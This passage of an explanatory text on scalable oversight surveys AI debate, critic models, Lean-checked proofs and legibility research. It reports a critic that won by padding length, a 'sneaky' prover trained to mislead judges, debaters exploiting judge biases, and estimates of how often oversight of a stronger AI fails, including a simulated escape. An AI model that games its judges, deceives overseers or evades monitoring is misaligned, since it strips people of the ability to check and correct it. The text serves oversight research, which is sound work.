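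For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books published in 2020. Two people read each book in full, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries on a scale of 1 to 7. The best model's summaries got a 6 more than 5% of the time and a 5 more than 15% of the time. Some of the people's summaries got the same scores, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the people's, and many read like lists of events.

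The readers also gave the finished summaries lower scores than raters had given any of the separate steps. Each rater judged a summary only against the text directly below it, so raters at one level accepted mistakes from the level below as fact. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand in a dance. The model, which saw only that passage, wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage, and raters further up had no reason to object. This is a small, harmless case of Yudkowsky's bureaucracy, in which everyone does a reasonable job and the result is wrong. The final summary may also omit a clue in a mystery, or resentment that grows a little in every chapter, because it never seems important enough to include at any one step.

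The model's help therefore made the overseers much faster than readers of the whole book, but less accurate. This falls short of amplification's aim, which is to make an overseer's judgment better than it would be without help, no matter how much time she had. More training at the upper levels didn't solve the problem. Models trained on the whole process did about as well as models trained only on the first section of each book, and the last whole-process model was noticeably worse than the one before it.

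The project also left out parts of the proposal. A fixed rule split the books, so neither the people nor the model had to decide which questions to ask. Wu and colleagues never trained a final model to summarise a whole book directly, which would have been the distillation step. Today's models can read most novels in one go, so this task no longer needs splitting.

### Long reasoning and teams of agents

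Recent AI systems use both steps of the loop, amplification and distillation. The amplification is the extra reasoning that models such as o3 do before they answer. Developers then distill this reasoning through training. They can have a model attempt each problem many times and train it on the attempts that reach the right answer. They also train small, fast models on the long reasoning of large ones.

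The main difference is how reasoning is judged. In mathematics and programming, the standard is usually a known answer or a test, so the model can learn a method that no person would have approved beforehand. This is much closer to AlphaGo Zero than to Christiano's plan. Christiano and colleagues say the key difference between their method and AlphaGo Zero's is that theirs has no such outside standard, because only the person's way of combining answers defines success. Systems trained on known answers can therefore reach better conclusions than their overseers would by thinking, but their success is weak evidence that the loop works on questions like the choice between trams and buses.

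Teams of agents resemble the amplified group more closely. Coding agents often hand parts of a large job to copies of themselves and combine the results. The nine Claude agents did worse when the researchers imposed a fixed workflow, which suggests that splitting the work rigidly, as Wu and colleagues did, can hold capable models back. But those agents were looking for methods that scored well against known answers, not helping a person judge something she could not judge alone.

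AI graders are closer to that purpose, because they stand in for an overseer who doesn't have time to rate everything. But when GPT-4.1 graded replies about health, it applied criteria that physicians had already written. An amplified overseer would also have to work out the criteria, with her helpers' advice, for replies that no physician could assess alone.

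## AI critics and debaters as help for human judges

Researchers can measure how much AI helpers improve an overseer's judgment by testing her on questions with known answers. In a design called sandwiching, non-experts work with an AI model that knows more about a subject than they do but less than experts. Researchers then check whether the non-experts can match the experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early version with known answers in place of the experts. People who chatted with an unreliable language model did substantially better than either the model or people working alone.

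AI helpers can be critics, which point out flaws in an answer, or debaters, which argue for opposing answers while a judge decides between them. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. That answer is wrong about half the time.

### Debate on questions people get wrong

Recent trials with human judges have mostly favoured debate, though the gains are modest. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. About half of them began with a false belief about their topic. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, and some then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The debate readers' accuracy rose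 from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who had a single adviser instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

After the debate, these judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when small groups voted and confident members' votes counted for more. Judges who were at least 85% sure after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total.

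*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on disputed claims about COVID-19 with 68 judges, half of whom held mainstream views and half of whom were sceptics. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but stayed at about 60% with a single adviser. When the adviser argued for the truth, judges who had started out wrong switched to the right answer 75% of the time, but when it argued for a falsehood, judges who had started out right gave up the right answer 51% of the time.

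An adviser that is wrong half the time is a weak rival for debate, and the same data give an idea of how a better one would do. Judges ended up right in 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it didn't. If the adviser is right with probability $p$, and judges respond to it in the same way, their accuracy will be about

$$0.84p + 0.37(1-p)$$

With help from an adviser that is right with probability $p$, the judges would exceed the 70% accuracy they reached with debate once $p$ is above 0.7. If the adviser were right 90% of the time, they would be right 79% of the time. That is less than the 90% they would get by copying its answers, and they would still be wrong in almost two-thirds of the cases where it was wrong. Debate is therefore most useful to an overseer who doesn't know how far to trust her adviser.

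### Showing evidence instead of verdicts

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested AI help with fact-checking single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time, while individual raters working alone were right 75.1%. The researchers then accepted the AI's verdict when it was confident and used a majority vote of raters for the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences. This raised accuracy to 89.3%. Giving those raters the search results and quotations that the AI had found raised accuracy further, to 91.3%.

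Raters did less well when they also saw the AI's conclusion with its reasoning or its confidence, because they tended to follow it even when it was wrong. Seeing two opposing arguments stopped this over-reliance but didn't make them more accurate. With practice, raters working alone reached 82.7%. By then, quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them do worse.

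In this system, the AI rates 85% of the sentences without any person looking at them. This is deference to the AI, and it is reasonable only because the researchers had compared the AI's confidence with known answers. People do assisted evaluation of the sentences the AI is unsure about.

### Code critics and hidden stories

The judges in these trials were mostly laypeople. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, came closer to testing experts. It used contractors with a median of five years' experience programming in Python. Some contractors hid subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and others spent about 50 minutes reviewing each piece. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to review code, caught substantially more of the bugs than the contractors did, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who could keep,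 edit or delete its comments caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer false reports.

OpenAI also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique substantially lowered the answer's rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of this difference may arise because the 24% covers only answers the critic flagged. Even so, the critiques led people to mark down answers that a human overseer had fully approved.

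False alarms are still a problem. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that AI reviewers of computer-chip designs rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. Asking the reviewers for their reasoning before their verdict helped more than any other change.

The best-known result for debate comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Human judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that they could not read. The debaters could read the stories, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. Judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. People who have read the stories should score at least 89%. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

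Much of the gain probably came from the quotations, which gave judges information from a story they hadn't read. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker AI models in place of human judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics and science. When the debaters had no hidden text to quote from, debate gave the judges little or no advantage over answering alone. When a single adviser chose which answer to defend, the judges found the adviser equally convincing whether the choice was right or wrong. They were much better at spotting a wrong choice in a debate.

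In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results. They paired stronger AI debaters with weaker AI judges on programming and logic problems. Debate helped in three of the five pairings, where judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

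### Training against a critic

A helper that works in a single test might still fail when an AI trains on the judge's approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using the approval of a judge, a smaller and weaker Gemini model. One copy of the stronger model wrote a solution, and another argued that it was wrong. The judge gave the solution a score $r$ between 0 and 1, and the critic earned $1-r$.

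Without the critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as the judge's approval kept rising. With the critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. The judge could solve only 66.7% of the problems itself, so an AI trained on the judge's approval ended up well above the judge's own performance. The critic raised the peak slightly, but it helped mainly by preventing the later decline. An overseer without an answer key could not have avoided that decline by stopping at the peak, because it could not tell when accuracy had peaked.

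In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge was biased towards length. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words fixed this but removed some useful explanation. Companies may still be some way from relying on such methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using them in production.

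### Why two debaters can do more than one

The case for debate began with a theorem by Irving and colleagues about judges with limited time. Such a judge can solve problems in the class P without help, and can check one adviser's answer to a problem in NP. The theorem shows that if two debaters argue perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. One PSPACE problem is working out who should win from a given position in Go when the number of turns is limited. Two perfect players can settle the question by playing on from that position, and the judge only has to see who wins.

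A simpler example shows how debate can save the judge work. Suppose one debater claims that a million numbers add up to a certain total, and the judge has time to look up only one of them. If the total is false, the other debater asks for the totals of the two halves and challenges one that is false, since at least one must be. They keep halving the disputed part, and after 20 rounds a single number is left for the judge to look up. If the original total is true, its defender can answer every challenge truthfully. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) gives a similar result for debate in general, where the judge has to read only about $\log n$ bits of the transcript for a question of length $n$.

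The original theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real AI has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates that the honest side can win with a manageable amount of work, even if its opponent has far more computing power. In the simplest version, one debater writes out its reasoning, the other points to a step it thinks is wrong, and a person checks that step, so the number of human checks stays the same however long the reasoning is.

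However, the honest debater must be able to find the wrong step. Suppose a debater falsely claims that a very large number is prime. The debater splits the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Its opponent can quickly show with a standard test that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor may be practically impossible. So the opponent doesn't know which range to challenge, and a random choice exposes the false claim only once in 1,000 debates. Theorists call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

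*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes that the opponent should instead estimate the probability that each smaller claim is true. The first debater must then say which estimate is too high or too low. If it can't find the flaw in its own argument either, it can't tell which estimate to attack, so it gains nothing by hiding the flaw. This guarantee applies only to arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the estimates. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops quick checks that work with only one AI.

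### Judges who make predictable mistakes

The theorems also assume that the judge gets her few checks right. Suppose the judge of the million numbers always misreads one 3 as an 8. If she checked numbers at random, this would hardly ever matter. But a dishonest debater who knew about it could claim a total that was five too high and attribute the extra five to that entry. The honest opponent would trace the error to that entry, and the judge would look it up, misread the 3 as an 8, and rule for the dishonest debater. A rare error by the judge can therefore decide every debate if a debater knows how to direct her to it.

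In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how easily debaters could exploit human biases. They had language models argue over detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches, for instance by making them longer or adding jargon. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the right suspect. Speaking order mattered more, with judges right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

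The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and they told the debaters which tactics to use. Their results don't show how often debaters would discover such tactics in training, but the critic that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained did learn to win by writing more. Noticing a slanted style may offer some protection, but only 30% of people correctly noticed which side was using one. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

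### Overseeing a much stronger AI

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the AI pulls ahead of its overseer. They used Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the overseer's rating in a game is $E_G$ and the AI's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

so an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about one game in 11. The researchers estimated how skill in four oversight games rises with a model's general ability, which they took from its rating on Chatbot Arena. Where the AI was 400 points ahead in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in finding hidden malicious code and 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company. The figure for debate looks much better than the others,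 but a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

These estimates already allow for raising the overseer in several steps, as iterated amplification does. In the version that Engels and colleagues studied, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed. Suppose the final AI is 800 points above the first overseer, and a point of general ability adds a point of skill both at overseeing and at evading oversight. With $n$ equal steps, the chance of success is

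$$P = \left(\frac{1}{1+10^{(800/n-A)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

where $A$ is the overseer's advantage over an AI of equal general ability.

| Number of steps | Success when $A = 400$ | Success when $A = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |
| 20 | 9% | under 0.001% |

Raising AI capability in small steps helps when overseeing is easier than evading oversight, but only up to a point, because each extra step is another chance to fail. When overseeing isn't easier, using more steps makes failure more likely.

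The percentages for the four games are rough because Engels and colleagues told models to act as adversaries in simplified games and treated the steps as independent. It is encouraging for debate that, on most of their question sets, more capable models were better judges, while more capable debaters were no better at defeating a given judge. An overseer who improves in this game would therefore gain an advantage over the debater.

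### Helpers that share the author's errors

A critic can warn the overseer only about errors it notices. Suppose an AI makes a serious error in 10% of its answers. If the critic misses 20% of these errors, 2% of all answers contain a serious error that the overseer isn't warned about. If the critic shares the AI's misconceptions and misses 70% of the errors, that figure rises to 7%, and the overseer may trust those answers more because a critic has approved them.

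AI models often make the same mistakes, and this overlap seems to increase as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern, especially between models that share a developer or underlying design. Debate often uses two copies of one model. Competition gives the critic a reason to look for errors, but it doesn't help the critic recognise a mistake it would have made itself.

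Adding more helpers of the same kind does little to solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By the formula for human raters who share working conditions, they are worth

$$\frac{10}{1+9\times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

independent judges. In up to 28% of the researchers' comparisons between AI systems, one system looked significantly better only because the calculation ignored these shared errors.

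Using different models on a panel of AI judges helps somewhat. When Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels of different models and fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, on panels of copies of the same model. If the leading models continue to converge, a mixed panel will offer less protection against shared mistakes. Human raters can still help because they make different mistakes. On the 280 sentences that the AI fact-checker was least sure about, Jain and colleagues found that it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided people, although the AI was the better judge overall.

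## Computer-checked proofs and explanations a person can follow

AI critics can share the mistakes of the AI they check, but mathematicians have a checker that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so exactly that a computer can verify every step. In autumn 2026 AI companies used it to support proofs too long for anyone to read in the time available. Legibility means how easily an overseer can follow and check the reasons for an answer. Lean proofs are a test case for legibility because an overseer can check one without being able to follow it.

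### How Lean checks a proof

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we can write the numbers as $2m$ and $2n$, where $m$ and $n$ are whole numbers. The proof has to name a whole number and show that its double is their sum. That number is $m+n$, because $2(m+n)=2m+2n$. A Lean proof contains the same number and equation. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by a fixed rule from definitions, earlier results or a few axioms, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. It doesn't matter if a large AI model found the steps by methods that nobody understands, because the kernel examines only the finished proof.

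The kernel itself can be faulty. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind that can let a false statement through. One safeguard is to check a proof with several independently written kernels. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports such checks for a claim about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. All 175,187 files of the proof compiled, the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and two independently written kernels accepted the whole proof, one of them in less than half an hour.

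A person still has to judge whether the formal statement has its intended meaning. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. Xena gives the example of a botched version that refers to natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so the statement is false because $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Lean accepts it as properly written, but the kernel will never accept a proof of it. An accidentally false statement therefore does little harm, but an accidentally easy one is worse because its proof will pass and establish less than people think.

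Reading a theorem's formal statement may take a moment or be a research project in itself. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but an expert needs to read only one line to understand the statement. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. To be sure what that theorem claims, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a wrongly defined group would probably have left a real one off the list and made the theorem false.

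Some Lean code doesn't state the result that people associate with it. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For instance, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code covered the conjecture itself. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a warning that people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the originals.

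Without formal code, an overseer has to rely on reviewers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that when researchers ran an AI reviewer called OSVerify on eleven OpenAI preprints about central problems in mathematics, it found a nontrivial mistake in each. OpenAI's own review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed them, although the main conclusions survived revision. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), which presents the method, states that it used no formal proof checker.

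Another case from the same notes shows that a serious error can survive several favourable reviews. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture about two ways of constructing a basis, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro fixed the argument, ChatGPT and Codex reviewed the new version three more times and noticed no problem, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof again. An overseer who had stopped after those three reviews would have approved a broken proof, and she still can't be sure that OSVerify has found the last mistake.

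### OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it for decades without a proof that its equations define a consistent quantum theory in four dimensions. That proof is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The other half is to show that the theory has a "mass gap", a minimum mass for its particles.

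On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof of the first half, along with other results. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and explains that it asked outside experts to act as shepherds, organising groups to make sense of them. The five shepherds for Yang–Mills theory were Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Gross, the chair, won a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, and Jaffe co-wrote the official description of the prize problem.

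The five kept the proof private while they examined it, which annoyed many mathematicians. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, for the French site Numerama, that the informal version ran to 1,147 pages. The committee therefore began with the Lean version, where it did not have to read every step. On 3 November it described its work as checking that the definitions and the statement of the problem matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the formal proof matched the informal account.

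Three weeks later, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported the result in their fourth statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. They wrote that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's proof passed them.

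A theorem of this kind would be too weak if it stated only that some quantum field theory in four dimensions satisfies the usual axioms. The simplest such theory, in which particles never affect one another, already satisfies them, as Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (*Formalization of QFT*, 2026) proved in Lean in March. A proof of the weak statement could therefore pass every kernel and reveal nothing about the strong force. Recognizing that the statement is too weak requires a good deal of physics knowledge, which no proof checker can supply.

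The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction rests on. Lean can't detect this, because a theorem is equally valid whoever first had the idea. The five members saw both problems as a reason to hold such results for a short, fixed period before release. But they thought the wider physics community should set that policy, and they would not delay releases in the meantime. On 25 November they released all the remaining OpenAI material they had, marked as unassessed and with a list of known problems.

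The AI had exceeded its overseers' own performance, since no physicist had managed the proof. It had probably also exceeded their ability to evaluate the proof unaided, because five people could hardly have verified 1,147 pages in a month. But they could evaluate it with a computer checking the steps, because they then needed only to understand what the theorem claimed, which they could do better than almost anyone. They had also rejected OpenAI's first test, which shows that they were not deferring to the company.

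Christiano's agent Arthur could produce a proof like this without being limited by Hugh's judgment. If Hugh has settled the statement and has Lean, he will approve any proof that Lean's kernel accepts, so Arthur can use whatever mathematics it knows. Hugh's approval is less reliable if the agent also writes the statement. Suppose it tries 100 formal versions of a hard conjecture, five of which are accidentally too easy, and it can prove all five but only 1% of the other 95. On average it will produce about six proofs, and 84% of them will be of the wrong statement. Hugh can avoid this by settling the statement before the search begins. For the Riemann hypothesis, Sutherland used a program to confirm that the theorems in the proof matched a separately published statement.

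Even a correct statement can differ from what a casual reader expects. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* describes OpenAI's solution of another Millennium Prize problem, in which a fluid that starts at rest develops a singularity, a point where its equations break down. A fluid at rest stays at rest unless something pushes it, so the result must involve an outside force, which the official problem allows. But the theorem doesn't settle whether a fluid can develop a singularity without an outside force, no matter how many kernels accept the proof.

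### Judging what a theorem means for encryption

A person can know exactly what a theorem states and still be unsure what to do about it. Suppose an AI finds a new attack on lattice cryptography, and Lean confirms the AI's proof of how long the attack takes. Lattice cryptography relies on problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, which its designers hope even quantum computers cannot solve.

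Suppose also that the attack's running time is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but more slowly than an exponential. The theorem would matter to most people only if it endangered encryption they use, and that depends on more than the type of growth. Say the best earlier attack on a problem of size $n$ takes $2^{n/8}$ steps and the new one takes $2^{(\log_2 n)^2}$.

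| Size of problem | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | $2^{32}$ steps | $2^{64}$ steps |
| 1,024 | $2^{128}$ steps | $2^{100}$ steps |
| 4,096 | $2^{512}$ steps | $2^{144}$ steps |

In this invented example, the new attack is much worse than the old one at the smallest size. At the middle size it is about 270 million times as fast as the old one, but still far too slow to use. A theorem about growth can therefore be true and important even if it doesn't lead to a practical attack.

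The Yang–Mills committee had to compare a formal statement with an established definition, and the answer would not change later. Cryptographers advising on a new attack would also have to judge how the theorem affects systems in use and predict whether other researchers will make the attack faster, a prediction that a proof checker's kernel cannot check.

People who run banks and hospitals would mostly follow the cryptographers' advice without reading the proof. They would still be deferring, but to human experts rather than to the AI. Formal proof would remove one source of doubt, but choosing which encryption to use would still depend on ordinary expert judgment.

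### Whether a correct result is what people wanted

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration against the way AI companies were treating their subject. More than 7,000 people signed it within a week. Tao (2026) gives the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but they object that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for mathematicians' actual goal of conceptual understanding.

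They argue that in the past, someone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly had a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it, until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists object that AI companies announce solutions in a rush, without taking the time to write them up properly, separate out the new methods or cite earlier work. If nobody does that work afterwards, the ideas never become part of the mathematics that people know and use. The medallists also fear that students, whose early problems serve mainly to train them, will lose that training if an AI supplies the answers.

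Solved problems were a good measure of understanding when solving one required understanding something new. AI systems that search directly for solutions can increase their number without increasing understanding by as much, which resembles overoptimisation of a reward model.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Nguyen agrees that understanding is the true value of mathematics but argues that what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, has always changed. Mathematicians came to accept symbolic calculation and then computer-assisted proofs. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups took decades and thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks interpreting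 an AI's proof may likewise take many mathematicians, and that this is not necessarily bad.

The comparison with the classification of finite simple groups is fair about length, but it leaves out that people wrote every part of that proof, so at least one person understood each part when it was new. An AI can produce a proof that no one yet understands. Whether mathematicians can catch up depends on how fast new proofs arrive, and 722 papers in a month is a lot for them to absorb.

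OpenAI gave a more practical answer in October, when it called its manuscripts raw data and appointed shepherds. In doing so, it conceded that a proof alone is not yet scientific understanding, but it left most of the work of producing that understanding to other people. The Yang–Mills committee said it would recruit experts and organise meetings to help the wider community understand the results.

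The two sides disagree less about what AI can do than about what it should aim at. Knowing that a theorem is correct may be enough for someone who needs to know whether a system is secure, but a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true gets little from a file that only a kernel can read. An approval-directed agent would have an advantage over one that aims only to solve problems. If Hugh values understanding, he will rate a proof higher when it comes with a clear explanation of its main idea, so Arthur will try to write one. But Hugh judges explanations far less reliably than Lean checks proofs, because an explanation can feel illuminating and still be misleading.

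### Training models to write checkable solutions

OpenAI had encountered a small version of this problem two years earlier. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct final answers, the models solved more problems, but people found the solutions harder to check. Human judges with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes on the heavily trained models' solutions as on those of less trained models. Such training rewards a cryptic solution as much as a clear one if the final answer is right.

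Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which estimated whether a solution was correct. The prover earned a reward for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained the verifier on both kinds of solution, so that it learned to reject the latest misleading ones. The helpful prover then had to write in a way that the sneaky one could not easily imitate, for instance by setting out steps that a weak model could follow.

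Human judges took no part in the game, but they too became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions as training went on. They became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same training also produced a model that was better at deceiving them.

When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model for both correctness and checkability, its accuracy rose only about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. They call this smaller gain a legibility tax. The model's solutions did, however, stay about as easy to check as before training.

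Whether this is worth paying depends on what happens when an overseer accepts a wrong answer. Suppose one model gets 70% of problems right, and she misjudges 20% of its solutions. A more legible model gets only 60% right, but she misjudges 10%. Out of 100 solutions from each:

| | Right answers she accepts | Wrong answers she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate model | 56 | 6 |
| More legible model | 54 | 4 |

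The two models are equally useful if accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a right one does good. If accepting a wrong answer does more harm than that, she is better off with the legible model, even though it has less knowledge.

The problems in the game were simple, and the researchers had the correct answers. They needed those answers to decide which solutions should earn the helpful reward. An overseer of new research does not have the answers in advance.

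By 2026 AI companies were separating the search for a mathematical proof from the work of making it checkable. An AI first finds a proof in whatever way works best and then translates it into a form that a computer can check. This takes more computing time, but the search does not lose accuracy for the sake of checkability. For the Navier–Stokes problem, translating and verifying the argument took GPT-6 Astra another 17 hours, according to The Next Web. But Kirchner and colleagues had wanted solutions that a person could judge, and a translation made for a computer did not provide that or address the medallists' complaint.

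### Checks that don't require understanding

A person can sometimes check an AI's answer without following how the AI reached it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a series of small checks justifies accepting a claim. In this scheme, only a check with a known chance of exposing a false claim counts as evidence, and that chance has to hold however cleverly the AI responds. The AI's explanation of its own reasoning doesn't count, because a model can give a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with how it found the answer.

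One of their examples is multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. An AI claims that $AB=C$, where each table has 100 rows and 100 columns. Multiplying $A$ by $B$ in the ordinary way takes a million multiplications. Instead, the overseer picks a random column $r$ of zeros and ones and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

This takes roughly 30,000 multiplications. If $C$ is right, the two sides are always equal. If any entry is wrong, they differ at least half the time, and the AI cannot prepare for the test because the overseer picks $r$ after it has committed to $C$. After five tests, a wrong $C$ has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing them all. She can check $C$ this way without learning how the AI multiplied the tables.

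People make slips, so more tests are not always better. If she carries out each test wrongly with probability $e$, then after $k$ tests

$$P(\text{accepts a wrong } C) \le \left(\tfrac{1}{2}+e\right)^{k}, \qquad P(\text{accepts a right } C) \ge (1-e)^{k}$$

When $e$ is 2%, a wrong answer passes five tests at most 3.8% of the time, and a right one passes at least 90% of the time. With twenty tests, a wrong answer almost never passes, but the guaranteed pass rate for a right one falls to 67%. Zhang and colleagues prove general versions of both limits. They also show that several small checks can work where a tired or inexpert person could not reliably do one large check.

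Their experiments used an AI instead of a human as the verifier. On two sets of very hard questions, answers the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. Most of those questions have no equivalent of the random column, so the verifier had to judge arguments instead of running a test with a known chance of success.

An overseer can approve an answer she doesn't understand if a wrong answer is very unlikely to pass her check, however capable the AI that produced it, and if the check covers everything about the answer that matters to her. A computer-checked proof meets both conditions if she has read the statement it proves. A timetable also meets them if she can list every rule it has to obey and have a computer test each one.

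Outside mathematics the second condition usually fails, and it can fail even for proofs. When Anthropic asked the mathematician behind Xena to look at its 13 million lines of Lean, the mathematician ran them only in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete the computer's files. The kernel would have confirmed Fermat's Last Theorem whether or not the code did this. The program in Yudkowsky's example would likewise pass every test of whether it solves a Rubik's Cube, even though it also transmits phone signals.

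An argument that an AI system is safe may be too complex for its reviewers to follow, and often nobody knows how to define "safe" formally. In Christiano's particle accelerator example, part of the argument can be formalized. A computer could check that the design follows from the equations of physics, which would remove much of the mystery from an argument that no person can follow. But someone would still have to check whether the equations describe the magnets the builders can buy, and whether the theorem covers the safety of the people who work near them.

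## Hurricane forecasts and prescriptions: approving an AI on its record

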